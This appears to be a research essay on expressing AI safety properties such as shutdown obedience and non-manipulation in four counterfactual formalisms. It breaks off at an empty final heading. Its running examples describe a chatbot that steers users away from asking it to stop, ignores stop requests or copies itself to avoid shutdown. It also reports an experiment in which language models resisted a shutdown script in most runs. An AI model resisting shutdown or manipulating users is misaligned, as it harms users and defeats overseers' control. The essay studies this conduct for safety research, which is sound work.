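# How well four counterfactual formalisms express safety properties of learning agents

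## Safety properties as claims about what would have happened

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Research on the safety of AI agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) relies on many such statements, often without calling them counterfactuals. Examples include the claims that an agent would have shut down if its user had asked, that a user's views would be the same if the agent had never talked to them, and that a forecast would have been right if nobody had read it.

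Each of these claims compares what happened with something that did not. In the first, the user never made the request and the agent kept running, but the claim is about a conversation in which the user did make it. In the second, the user talked to the agent, and the claim compares the user's views with those the same person would hold without it. This standard is stricter than a ban on manipulation because it also covers rational persuasion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes from manipulation because it works by honest argument. In the third, people read the forecast and acted on it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, and a confident forecast partly brings about the outcome it predicts. The claim about the unread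 forecast is about a world in which neither the founder nor her investors saw it.

Logs record only what happened, so anyone who asserts one of these properties needs an account of how what happened is linked to what would have happened. Statisticians and computer scientists have built several formal languages for this, including potential outcomes, structural causal models, twin networks and single-world intervention graphs. These languages share a basic vocabulary, which one example can introduce.

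### A chatbot and a request to stop

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a future, highly competent chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others do not. By shaping the conversation, the chatbot may influence whether the user asks it to stop. It may also fail to stop when asked, for instance by opening a new chat window and carrying on there. The model has five main variables, in order of occurrence:

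- D1, the agent's first action, such as steering the user away from the thought of leaving
- H, the user's request, where H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means that the user lets the agent continue
- D2, the agent's response to the request
- S, the shutdown itself, where S = 0 means that the agent has shut down and S = 1 that it is still running
- U, the user's utility, a number for how well things turn out for the user

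D2 and S are separate because an attempt to stop can fail. An agent that set up copies of itself at D1 may be unable to shut them all down at D2. But a user who can cut the power stops the agent whatever it does at D2.

A counterfactual refers to a single episode, which is one run of the agent with one human. A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Carey and Everitt compare a "respect-obey" policy, which leaves the user alone and then follows the instruction, with a "manipulate-invert" policy, which manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The exogenous variables are unmodelled background factors, such as the user's mood and, for a language model, the random draws by which it picks its words. Together with the policy and the causal model's equations, they determine everything else in the episode.

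The intervention do(H = 0) sets H to 0 from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. A tester who sends the stop request herself, whatever the user wanted, comes close to performing this intervention. In a given episode, S(0) is the value S would take if H were set to 0, and S(1) is the value it would take if H were set to 1. So S(0) = 0 means "would shut down if asked", and S(1) = 1 means "would keep running if not asked".

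A claim about what would have happened "in a given episode" depends on that episode's hidden conditions, which observations may not reveal. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) makes this point for simulated robots. A counterfactual there compares two actions under the same hidden disturbances, such as friction and contact, but two models can agree on every visible trajectory and still disagree about which disturbances produced a particular run. Similarly, two analysts with identical chatbot logs may attribute one conversation to different moods and different random draws, and so disagree about what a request would have done in it.

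### Rates and single episodes

Most of the evidence about shutdown consists of rates. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the problem as designing agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and do not try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that the next call for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the study, all from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4), resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

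Such a figure describes a model's behaviour over many episodes. It doesn't show whether a particular run in which no warning came would have resisted if one had come. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses a medical example to distinguish whether a treatment works in general from whether it works for Alice. A treatment can help on average and still harm her.

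The two kinds of answer can differ. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) repeat an example about a bet that pays $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the choice of guess has no effect on average winnings. But someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails on that flip. The coin's landing is an exogenous variable, which the first answer averages over and the second holds fixed. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may need only the average, but an investigator asking whether a request would have averted a particular accident needs the second answer.

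### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the upper two with a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is a question about doing. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a question about imagining, because it concerns an alternative to what actually happened.

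A hypothetical chatbot shows how much the answers can differ. Of its 100 users, 50 are easily persuaded. The chatbot uses its first action to talk these 50 out of ever asking it to stop, and it would ignore them if they did ask. It doesn't try to persuade the other 50, and it obeys them. Of these, 40 ask it to stop. The chatbot always keeps running if nobody asks it to stop.

| Layer | Shutdown question | Answer for this chatbot |
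|---|---|---|
| Seeing | When users ask the chatbot to stop, how often does it shut down? | 40 of 40 |
| Doing | If a tester sent the request in every episode, how often would it shut down? | 50 of 100 |
| Imagining | In the episodes where nobody asked and it ran on, how often would it have shut down if asked? | 10 of 60 |

In symbols, the answer to the first question is P(S = 0 | H = 0), to the second P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)), and to the third P(S(0) = 0 | H = 1, S = 1). Carey and Everitt distinguish the first two cases by calling a policy obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, and obedient "on distribution" if it never ignores a request that users in fact make. This chatbot is obedient on distribution, because it influences which users ask, but it does not meet the stronger definition.

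The gap between layers extends beyond this example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a theorem by Bareinboim and others that observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities underdetermined for almost all structural causal models. An experiment or an assumption can help where more observational logs cannot, but even a perfect experiment cannot answer some questions in the third layer.

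### One world or two

A single-world claim is about quantities that can all occur together under one set of imposed values. "The chatbot shuts down whenever someone asks" is one, since a tester can impose the request and watch. A cross-world claim is about how outcomes under conflicting interventions would jointly behave in one episode. An example is "in this episode the chatbot would have shut down if asked and would have kept running if not", or S(0) = 0 together with S(1) = 1. H cannot be 0 and 1 at once, so a tester cannot observe both outcomes. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2007) describe this obstacle in medicine, where nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives and does not receive a treatment.

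The division between one world and two does not exactly match the division between doing and imagining. One example is the share of users, among those who were not going to request a shutdown, for whom the chatbot would have shut down if the request had come anyway. A claim about this share is a single-world claim, because what the user was about to do and what the chatbot does after an imposed request can both occur in one episode. Yet Wang and colleagues point out that do-notation cannot express it directly. Pearl's convention places quantities of this type in the third layer, but Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, place them in the second because they do not depend on the joint distribution of two conflicting outcomes.

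If a chatbot sometimes shuts down without a request, it matters how its outcomes with and without a request are paired within each episode. Suppose a tester runs a very large number of episodes and tosses a coin in each one to decide whether to send the request. The chatbot shuts down in 60% of the episodes with a request and in 40% of those without one. Wu and Wang use the same percentages for survival with and without a treatment, and show that very different populations fit them. The table recasts their two populations as two chatbots, A and B.

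| | Would shut down if not asked | Would keep running if not asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would shut down if asked | A: 40%, B: 10% | A: 20%, B: 50% | 60% |
| Would keep running if asked | A: 0%, B: 30% | A: 40%, B: 10% | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The experiment fixes the totals but not q, the share of episodes in which the chatbot would shut down whether or not it was asked. This share can be anything from 0% to 40%, and the other three cells follow from it by subtraction. Chatbots A and B have the same totals but different values of q, so further trials of this kind could not distinguish them. Among episodes in which nobody asked and the chatbot kept running, the probability that it would have shut down if asked is 20/60, or one third, for A and 50/60, or five sixths, for B. B looks better by that measure, but in 30% of its episodes a request to shut down would keep it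 running when it would otherwise have shut down, which never happens with A.

One assumption that can close the gap is monotonicity, which here means that a request never causes a chatbot to keep running when it would otherwise have stopped. This sets the lower left cell to zero, leaving only A. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists a quantity of this type as an "assumption", in contrast to the experiments a researcher can carry out. A doctor may have biological grounds for believing that a drug never harms the people it is meant to help. The assumption is much harder to defend for a chatbot trained to prolong conversations, because the manipulate-invert policy puts every episode in the cell that must be empty under monotonicity.

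The exception is a chatbot that shuts down in 100% of episodes with a request. The lower row is then empty, so the rate also determines what would have happened in each episode. This is one reason to require a probability of exactly 1, as Carey and Everitt do. At 99%, the strength of the guarantee depends on how often the chatbot keeps running without a request. If it keeps running in 60% of unprompted episodes, at most one in sixty of the episodes in which it kept running would have gone on despite a request. If it keeps running in only 2%, the share could be as high as half.

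The claim about the user's views has the same problem, but more severely. Suppose half of all users support some policy after a month with the chatbot, and half of a comparison group support it after a month without. These figures are consistent with the chatbot changing nobody's mind, and equally consistent with it turning every supporter into an opponent and every opponent into a supporter. Equal averages therefore do not establish "This user would hold the same views", which is a cross-world claim. The forecast is an easier case, at least as a general property of the forecaster, because someone can seal its forecasts and compare them with what happens. The question becomes cross-world when people have read a particular forecast and we ask, given what then happened, what would have happened if they had not read it.

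Some statisticians conclude that cross-world claims should be abandoned. In 2000, Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to interventions. De Lara agrees that the data give no basis for choosing between tables like A's and B's. He would still keep cross-world claims, because concepts such as harm to an individual depend on them, but he wants analysts to state the choice openly and separately from what experiments support. De Lara's approach seems better for safety claims, but the developer will often make the choice and has an interest in the table that makes the agent look better.

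### What it takes to express a property

Logicians use "express" in a narrow sense. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), for example, each of the three layers has its own symbolic language, and a higher layer is more expressive because its statements can distinguish models that statements in the lower layers cannot. By that standard, a language can express a safety property if the property can be written as a grammatical sentence in it.

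From here on, a formalism expresses a safety property if it meets three conditions. First, we can write the claim in its language without turning it into a different claim. Second, we can state the assumptions that link the actual episode to the hypothetical one, so that others can dispute them. Third, some evidence bears on the claim, even if it only narrows the range of answers. The trial of the two chatbots provides such evidence. Whichever table is correct, the request makes the difference between running on and shutting down in at least 20% and at most 60% of episodes.

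## Four languages applied to one shutdown example

The hypothetical chatbot has 100 users and talks half of them out of ever asking it to stop. This example is simple enough to write out in full in each language, using only three of the variables: the request H, the shutdown S and the first action D1, which is 1 if the chatbot steers the user away from the thought of leaving and 0 if it leaves the user alone. This chatbot always stops when it tries to, so D2 would only duplicate S.

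Four claims about the chatbot will show what each language can do:

- The imposed rate is how often the chatbot would shut down if a tester sent the request in every episode.
- The rate without a natural request is the same rate among episodes in which the user was not going to ask.
- The joint claim is that the chatbot would shut down if asked and would keep running if not asked.
- The nested claim is that the chatbot would shut down if it had steered the user but the user had still made whatever request they would have made if left alone.

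### Potential outcomes

In the language of potential outcomes, S(0) and S(1) are primitives. An analyst attaches both to every episode and need not say what produces them. For this chatbot there are three kinds of episode:

| Kind of episode | Number | H | S(0) | S(1) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot steers the user | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot leaves the user alone, user asks | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
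| Chatbot leaves the user alone, user doesn't ask | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column follows from the three before it by consistency, the assumption that setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. In symbols, S = S(H), so the logged value is S(0) when the user asks and S(1) when the user doesn't. Only this assumption connects the hypothetical columns to the logs.

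Writing S(0) also assumes that the treatment has no hidden versions, which is one of the two parts of what statisticians call the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. A request to stop can be ill-defined too. If the chatbot obeys a stop button but ignores a typed request, S(0) has no definite value until the analyst says which of them H = 0 stands for.

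The other assumption is that episodes do not interfere with each other. Vaccines break this assumption, because one person's risk of infection depends on whether the neighbours are vaccinated. A chatbot that remembers past conversations, or whose developer retrains it on them, also breaks it, because Monday's request may change how the chatbot responds on Tuesday. The analyst can restore the assumption by treating a series of linked conversations as one episode, but then has far fewer episodes to learn from.

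The analyst can read three of the four claims from the table. The imposed rate, P(S(0) = 0), is again 50 in 100, and the rate without a natural request, P(S(0) = 0 | H = 1), is again 10 in 60. The joint claim, S(0) = 0 and S(1) = 1, holds in 50 of 100 episodes. The nested claim is S(D1 = 1, H(D1 = 0)) = 0, where H(D1 = 0) is the request the user would make if left alone. The notation can express this claim, but the table has no columns for outcomes under an imposed D1, so the analyst would have to add them.

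### Structural causal models

An SCM starts one step further back, with the equations that generate the table. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, define one by its exogenous variables, the variables the model explains, a function for each of these, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Two exogenous variables are enough for the chatbot. T is 1 for users who are easily persuaded, who make up half of the total. W is 1 for users who would come to want to stop if left alone, who make up 80%. T and W are independent. The equations are:

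- D1 = T, because the chatbot steers exactly those users it can persuade.
- H = 0 if W = 1, unless D1 = 1 and T = 1. Otherwise H = 1. A user who would want to stop asks, unless steering has worked.
- S = 0 if H = 0 and D1 = 0. Otherwise S = 1. The chatbot obeys only the users it has left alone.

To find S(0) for a given user, we replace the equation for H with H = 0 and solve the remaining equations with the same T and W. For an easily persuaded user, D1 is 1, so S(0) = 1. For anyone else, D1 is 0, so S(0) = 0. Repeating this with H = 1 reproduces the whole table.

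Consistency, which was an assumption about potential outcomes, is now a theorem. Correa and Bareinboim argue that in an episode where H's equation already gives 0, replacing that equation with the constant 0 leaves every other variable unchanged. This holds for any distribution of the exogenous variables.

This approach relies instead on autonomy, the assumption that replacing one equation leaves the others intact. Wang and colleagues warn that real interventions can violate it, for example when a treatment changes how patients behave or how they report their outcomes. A chatbot that can tell a tester's message from a user's would also violate it, because its equation for S would change during the test. The measured rate would then not be the rate for real users.

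The equations also determine the shutdown rate in the nested claim. If the chatbot had left everyone alone, 80% of users would have asked it to shut down, and it would have shut down in 80% of episodes. If it had steered everyone, it would have ignored every request. The nested claim combines the requests from the first case with the chatbot's behavior from the second, so the nested rate is 0%. Steering therefore both prevents requests and stops the chatbot from obeying them, and the nested claim isolates the second effect.

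The measured effect of steering depends on whether the analyst fixes the request at the value it would naturally have taken or at a chosen value. With H = 0 imposed on everyone, steering lowers the shutdown rate from 100% to 0%, not from 80%. The lecture slides *Counterfactual Reasoning* (Ferreira, 2026) make the same distinction with a toy model in which hepatitis can kill directly or by causing fibrosis. Hepatitis raises the probability of death by one half if the analyst fixes fibrosis as absent, but by only one quarter if fibrosis stays at the level it would have had without hepatitis.

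Correa and Bareinboim show how to remove the nesting. The nested rate is a sum over the possible requests h:

P(S(D1 = 1, H(D1 = 0)) = 0) = Σ_h P(S(D1 = 1, H = h) = 0, H(D1 = 0) = h)

Each term refers to an episode in which D1 is both 1 and 0, so the nested claim is a cross-world claim.

Writing equations also requires choices that the verbal description left open, such as why the chatbot would ignore the users it steers. It could do so because it has steered them, as in the equations above, or because they are easily persuaded, in which case S = 0 if H = 0 and T = 0. Both versions produce the same table, but in the second the nested rate is 40%, because the chatbot would obey the 40 users in 100 who are hard to persuade and would want to stop.

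Wang and colleagues describe the reverse translation, from a set of potential outcomes to an SCM. The exogenous variable for S is the pair (S(0), S(1)), and the equation for S selects the entry that matches H. Chatbots A and B, which no randomised trial of requests could distinguish, have the same equation but different probabilities for the pairs. An SCM built this way contains no more information about mechanisms than the table it came from.

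### Twin networks

A twin network is a graph of the SCM calculation, which solves the same equations twice. Balke and Pearl introduced the method in 1994 in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Counterfactual Queries*. Ferreira builds the graph by drawing the actual variables and a second copy for the hypothetical world, joining both copies to the same exogenous variables, and removing the arrows into the variable the intervention sets. For the chatbot, D1, H and S form the actual copy, and D1\*, H\* and S\* form the hypothetical one. Because H\* is set to 0 and has lost its incoming arrows, T points to D1, D1\* and H, and W points only to H.

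Suppose that a log shows an episode in which nobody asked and the chatbot kept running. Would it have shut down if asked? The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background. Sixty episodes in 100 fit the log, and in 50 of them the user is easily persuaded. So T = 1 has probability five sixths.
2. Intervene. Set H\* to 0 in the hypothetical copy.
3. Predict. S\* is 0 only if T = 0, so the chatbot would have shut down with probability one sixth.

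This matches the 10 in 60 from the table. If we also learn from the log that the chatbot left the user alone, T must be 0 and the probability rises to 1. This method suits investigations of single incidents because more evidence about the episode makes the answer more precise.

These answers require the equations and the distribution of T and W. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl's companion paper, shows how to calculate the counterfactual probability exactly from a prior probability over the mechanisms, and how to calculate bounds on it when only the conditional probabilities of the observable variables are known.

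For the joint claim, we intervene in both copies, setting H to 0 in one and 1 in the other. To also use evidence from the actual episode, we need a third copy. For the nested claim, we set D1 to 0 in one copy and take the resulting request, then set D1 to 1 in the other copy and impose that request there.

### Independences that a twin network hides

Researchers also use causal graphs to find which quantities are independent, because independence often lets them replace a quantity they cannot observe with one they can. The usual test is d-separation. Two variables are d-separated, given the variables whose values we know, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it along the arrows or forks outwards from it. A variable where two arrowheads meet blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it affects.

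Once we know whether the chatbot steered the user, learning whether the user asked tells us nothing more about whether the chatbot would shut down on request. In symbols, H and S(0) are independent given D1, because S(0) depends only on D1. But the twin network has a path from H back to T, forward to D1\* and on to S\*. Knowing D1 does not block this path, because it runs through D1\*, so the test does not detect the independence.

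The test fails because D1 and D1\* are the same quantity, which the graph does not show. The request comes after the steering and cannot change it, so the two copies agree in every episode. Ferreira works through an example of the same shape, in which the path closes once the duplicate is added to the list of known variables. Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs* (2013), attribute the general problem to variables in twin networks that determine one another. Because of these variables, d-separation is not complete, meaning that it misses some independences that hold in every model with the given graph. Any independence it does find is genuine, but an analyst may mistake a failure to find one for evidence of dependence and give up on a quantity that the data could have supplied.

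Richardson and Robins describe a related mistake by Pearl himself. His example has two treatments in sequence, with a measurement Z between them. He correctly used a twin network to show that the final outcome under both treatments depends on the second treatment actually received, given Z and the first treatment. He then wrongly concluded that this dependence persists when the first treatment takes the value that the hypothetical regime would impose. For that value, the dependence disappears because, by consistency, Z equals the measurement that the regime would have produced, but the dependence can remain for other values of the first treatment.

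One repair is to merge the duplicates. Shpitser and Pearl's counterfactual graphs do this, but they apply to particular events, such as "the user asked", and a test for whole variables can require exponentially many graphs. Correa and Bareinboim's Ancestral Multi-World Network needs only one. To build it for the question about H, S(0) and D1, we proceed as follows:

1. Drop any intervention that cannot affect the variable it is attached to. D1 under an imposed request becomes plain D1.
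2. List the causal ancestors of each quantity in its own world, and draw the arrows between them. Here D1 points to both H and S(0).
3. Add the hidden common causes. T points to D1 and H.
4. If a variable appears in more than one version, add an exogenous variable that points to all of them. No variable does here.

Every path from H to S(0) now runs through D1, and conditioning on D1 blocks them all. Correa and Bareinboim prove that d-separation on this network is complete, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph and the number of worlds. For the joint claim, both S(0) and S(1) would appear in the network, joined by D1 and by any randomness in the chatbot's reply. The network would then show that the two may be dependent, but not how often they coincide.

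### Single-world intervention graphs

Richardson and Robins avoid duplicates in another way, by splitting the variable that the tester sets and leaving the rest of the graph in one piece. For an imposed request, the steps are:

1. Split H into two halves. The random half, still called H, is what the user does or was about to do. It keeps the arrows that come into H.
2. Label the other half h = 0. This is the request the tester imposes, and it keeps the arrow from H to S.
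3. Relabel everything downstream of the imposed half. S becomes S(0), while D1 keeps its name because the request does not affect it.

H and S(0) now appear together on one graph. No arrow runs from H to S(0), because the chatbot responds to the message it receives, not the one the user had in mind. The two are still connected through D1, but conditioning on D1 blocks every path between them. The graph therefore shows that H and S(0) are independent given D1, which the twin network did not show.

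It also yields a formula for the rate without a natural request:

P(S(0) = 0 | H = 1) = Σ_d P(S = 0 | H = 0, D1 = d) × P(D1 = d | H = 1)

Independence lets us replace H = 1 with H = 0 in the first factor, and consistency then lets us replace S(0) with S. In the 60 episodes without a request, the chatbot left the user alone in 10 and steered the user in 50. It always obeys users it left alone and never obeys users it steered, so the total is again 10/60. But we can't get the figure for steered users from the logs, because those users never make requests. A tester has to send requests on their behalf.

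The two halves of H, its natural value and its imposed value, have a physical interpretation. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, explain that the theory supposes one could observe the natural value and, an instant later, impose another, after which the natural value has no further effects. A chat interface could do this by recording the user's message and delivering a different one. Pearl's do-operator overwrites the natural value, so do-notation has no symbol for it. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, keeps both values without using potential outcomes, by treating them as two variables that are equal in ordinary data but can differ under intervention.

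The condition that the natural value has no further effects can fail. If the interface withholds a user's "stop" message, the user may see that the chatbot has carried on and then shut the chatbot down. The graph would then need an arrow from H to the shutdown.

Setting h to 1 produces a second graph, which contains S(1) instead of S(0), so the two outcomes never appear in the same graph. Richardson and Robins intended this, because even randomised experiments generally determine only the distributions within each single world. Ferreira lists two quantities that a SWIG therefore cannot represent: the effect of a treatment among people who would die without it, and the direct effect of hepatitis with fibrosis at its natural level. For the same reason, a SWIG cannot express the joint claim or the nested claim about the chatbot.

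### The four claims side by side

| Claim | Potential outcomes | SCM | Twin network | SWIG | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rate | P(S(0) = 0) | Solve with H = 0 | Set H\* = 0, read S\* | S(0) on the graph for h = 0 | 50% |
| Rate without a natural request | P(S(0) = 0), given H = 1 | Solve as it stands and with H = 0, using the same T and W | Condition on H = 1, set H\* = 0, read S\* | H and S(0) on the graph for h = 0 | 17% |
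| Joint claim | P(S(0) = 0, S(1) = 1) | Solve with H = 0 and with H = 1 | Set H = 0 in one copy and 1 in the other | No graph contains both | 50% |
| Nested claim | P(S(D1 = 1, H(D1 = 0)) = 0) | Solve for H with D1 = 0, then for S with D1 = 1 and that H | One copy for each value of D1 | No graph contains both values of D1 | 0% |

The SWIG column has gaps because SWIG users have no graph from which to derive anything about the joint claim. They can still write the claim down, because SWIGs label their variables as potential outcomes.

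Do-notation has a different gap, which is that it cannot express the rate in episodes without a natural request. An SCM can, because its equations assign a value to every potential outcome in every episode. Someone who says that "Pearl's framework" cannot express a safety property should therefore specify whether they mean do-notation or the equations.

### When an SCM can represent a potential-outcome model

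Pearl has argued that the two frameworks are equivalent, so that any theorem in one is a theorem in the other, and some philosophers and statisticians disagree. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, work out what equivalence requires. In their definition, an SCM represents a potential-outcome model if it gives the same joint probabilities to all the potential outcomes that the model defines. They prove that such an SCM exists exactly when it is possible to fill in all the missing potential outcomes, for every variable and every intervention, without breaking either of two rules:

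- Composition: if Y comes out as y and Z as z in some episode, then setting Y to y leaves Z at z.
- Reversibility: if setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y when neither is set.

Both rules must also hold when another intervention is already in place. Consistency is the special case of composition in which no other intervention is in place.

Nothing in the definition of a potential-outcome model prevents it from breaking these rules. Suppose that in some episode the user types "stop" and the chatbot shuts down, but it would have ignored the same request from a tester's script. An analyst who codes both requests as H = 0 must record H = 0, S = 0 and S(0) = 1. This contradicts consistency, and no SCM with these variables fits it. The contradiction disappears if H has separate values for typed and scripted requests.

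Ibeling and Icard prove that any potential-outcome model is a coarser description of one that an SCM can represent, so every failure can be explained in this way. This suggests that when a shutdown test appears to violate consistency, testers should look for a difference that affects the chatbot's behavior but isn't recorded in the coding scheme.

Some failures are harder to spot, as in a family of models that Ibeling and Icard construct with an assigned treatment, a treatment received and an outcome. We can read the assignment as a tester's instruction to the user on whether to request shutdown, the treatment received as the request, and the outcome as shutdown. Every user complies, and the instruction never affects the outcome once the request is fixed. But in a share ε of episodes, the chatbot would shut down if someone imposed the request alone, but not if someone imposed it together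 with either instruction. No single entry breaks a rule, yet no SCM fits unless ε is zero, because the instruction still takes one of its two values when someone imposes only the request.

An experiment that randomises the instruction gives an estimated effect of one half for every model in the family, but the true effect of the request is one half plus ε, where ε can be as large as one quarter. To trust the estimate, an analyst needs a principle that SCMs guarantee but potential outcomes alone do not. Ibeling and Icard conclude that much of the potential-outcomes literature tacitly assumes something like an underlying SCM.

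### What the graphs leave out and what independent errors add

A causal graph shows only which variables may affect which, so it cannot express some assumptions that are easy to write with potential outcomes. One is monotonicity, which here means that if S(1) = 0, then S(0) = 0. Ibeling and Icard point out that no graph with an arrow from the treatment to the outcome implies a rule of this kind. Anyone who relies on monotonicity has to state it separately.

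A missing arrow can also be ambiguous. If an analyst draws no arrow from a chatbot to its user's political views, this could mean that the chatbot changes nobody's views, or only that the changes cancel out across users. Richardson and Robins (2023) separate these readings by how they label a SWIG. If a variable's label lists only the interventions that are still its causal ancestors, a missing arrow means no effect on any individual. If the label lists every earlier intervention, a missing arrow means no direct effect on the population's distribution. An analyst whose safety case relies on a missing arrow should state which reading applies.

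The largest differences come from the assumption that the exogenous variables for different equations (statisticians call them "errors") are independent. This assumption is much stronger than it looks. Many authors include it in the definition of a "structural causal model" (SCM), but the definition used here does not.

A chatbot's S(0) and S(1) could behave like two independent coin flips, with a user who asks exactly in the episodes where the flips agree. From H we could then infer nothing about S(0) alone or S(1) alone, but we could infer whether they are equal, and hence whether the request would have made any difference. The SWIG assumptions permit this pattern because they concern one imposed value at a time. Assuming independent errors rules it out, because H is then independent of the pair (S(0), S(1)).

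Wang and colleagues count the restrictions for a model with three binary variables: a covariate, a treatment and an outcome. The joint distribution of all potential outcomes has 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding leaves 123 and is enough to identify the average effect of the treatment. Assuming independent errors leaves 19. Most of the extra 104 restrictions are cross-world independences, which even a randomised experiment cannot test.

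The answer to a nested claim can depend on these restrictions. Suppose we test the version of the chatbot that ignores easily persuaded users whether or not it has steered them. One experiment would show that 80% of users request shutdown if the chatbot leaves them alone. Another would show that the chatbot shuts down in 50% of episodes if it is made to steer everyone and then receives a request. With cross-world independence, we can multiply these rates to get a nested rate of 40%. Without that assumption, the users who would request shutdown and the users whom the chatbot would obey could overlap more or less than chance predicts, so the same results are consistent with any nested rate from 30% to 50%.

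## Which counterfactual claims an experiment can check

For the chatbot that ignores easily persuaded users, two experiments showed only that the nested rate was between 30% and 50%. Adding the assumption of cross-world independence narrowed it to exactly 40%, but researchers disagree about whether a causal graph justifies that assumption.

### Two readings of one graph

In the graph where steering (D1) affects both the request (H) and the shutdown (S), and the request also affects the shutdown, suppose a tester tosses a coin to decide whether the chatbot steers. This rules out hidden causes of steering. Let H(d) be the request the user would make with D1 set to d, and let S(d, h) be the shutdown with D1 set to d and H set to h. When S has a single value, as in S(0), the tester still sets only the request. Each episode then has seven quantities: D1, two versions of H and four versions of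 S.

Under the single-world reading, the variables D1, H(d) and S(d, h) are mutually independent for each choice of d and h. For example, if the chatbot steers everyone, knowing whether a user would still ask does not help predict whether the chatbot would obey an imposed request. This reading comes from Robins's "finest fully randomized causally interpreted structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG) model, which underlies SWIGs.

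The other reading is the SCM with independent errors, which statisticians abbreviate as NPSEM-IE, for "non-parametric structural equation model with independent errors". The error for H settles both H(0) and H(1), and the error for S settles all four versions of S. If the errors are independent, D1, the pair of requests and the set of four shutdowns must be independent too. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, work this out for a graph of the same shape. One consequence is that S(1, h) is independent of H(0), even though no episode has the steering both on and off. This cross-world independence gives a formula for the nested rate:

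P(S(1, H(0)) = 0) = Σ_h P(S(1, h) = 0) × P(H(0) = h)

Ordinary experiments supply both factors.

Steen and Vansteelandt's example is a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet. Suppose we ask how much of the workshops' effect on depression comes from helping people find work. The answer depends partly on whether the people the workshops help into work are also those whose mood improves most when they have a job. Randomising the workshops doesn't reveal this, and neither would randomising the jobs. Cross-world independence supplies the missing information by assuming that the two tendencies are unrelated.

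Papers that analyse AI agents with causal influence diagrams, in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others its utilities, usually assume independent errors as well.

### The objection and the reply

Richardson and Robins object that the independent-error assumption is untestable and adds a vast number of restrictions that are unnecessary for most purposes. It also lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure. In their view, this breaks the link between experiments and causal inference.

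An example from their 2013 paper on SWIGs shows how a dependence can hide from every such experiment. Here is a chatbot version of it. Half of all users are restless. If a chatbot leaves its users alone, the restless ones ask it to stop, the others don't, and it does as the user wishes. If it steers them, nobody asks. A tester can then send a request on a user's behalf, and three chatbots differ in how they respond:

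| | C1: obeys for restless users | C2: obeys for the other users | C3: obeys at random, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ask if left alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shutdowns on an imposed request after steering | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nested rate | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Restlessness shows only when the chatbot leaves the user alone, and the chatbots differ only after steering. So in any single world, either the request or the response to it is the same for everyone, and the single-world independences hold for all three chatbots. An analyst who assumes independent errors would report 25% for each. That figure is badly wrong for C1 and C2, and no experiment on D1, H and S would reveal the mistake.

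In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim reply in defense of SCMs. They accept that no known experiment can test some of the independences in an SCM. But they argue that testability depends on which physical actions an experimenter can take, not on whether a claim involves more than one world. Their example is the effect of a treatment on people who would naturally have chosen something else, which corresponds to the chatbot's rate without a natural request. They count this quantity as cross-world because the natural choice comes from the undisturbed system and the outcome from an altered one. Yet an experimenter who can record the choice before overriding it can measure the quantity directly. They add that researchers may rely on background knowledge for what they cannot test, provided they know which assumptions remain untested.

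They also criticise FFRCISTG graphs for leaving out correlated errors. In one example, a treatment X is 1 for 40% of people, and Y(0) is 1 for 70% of these people but only 30% of the others. X = 1 and Y(0) = 1 then occur together in 28% of cases, whereas independence would give 18.4%. A graph with only an arrow from X to Y implies that X and Y(0) are independent, so it is wrong. But this criticism doesn't seem to apply to FFRCISTG graphs. Richardson and Robins leave out only dependences that no randomised experiment could detect. An experimenter could detect this one by recording X before imposing X = 0, so Richardson and Robins would include a hidden common cause of X and Y in the graph.

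### One pass through each mechanism

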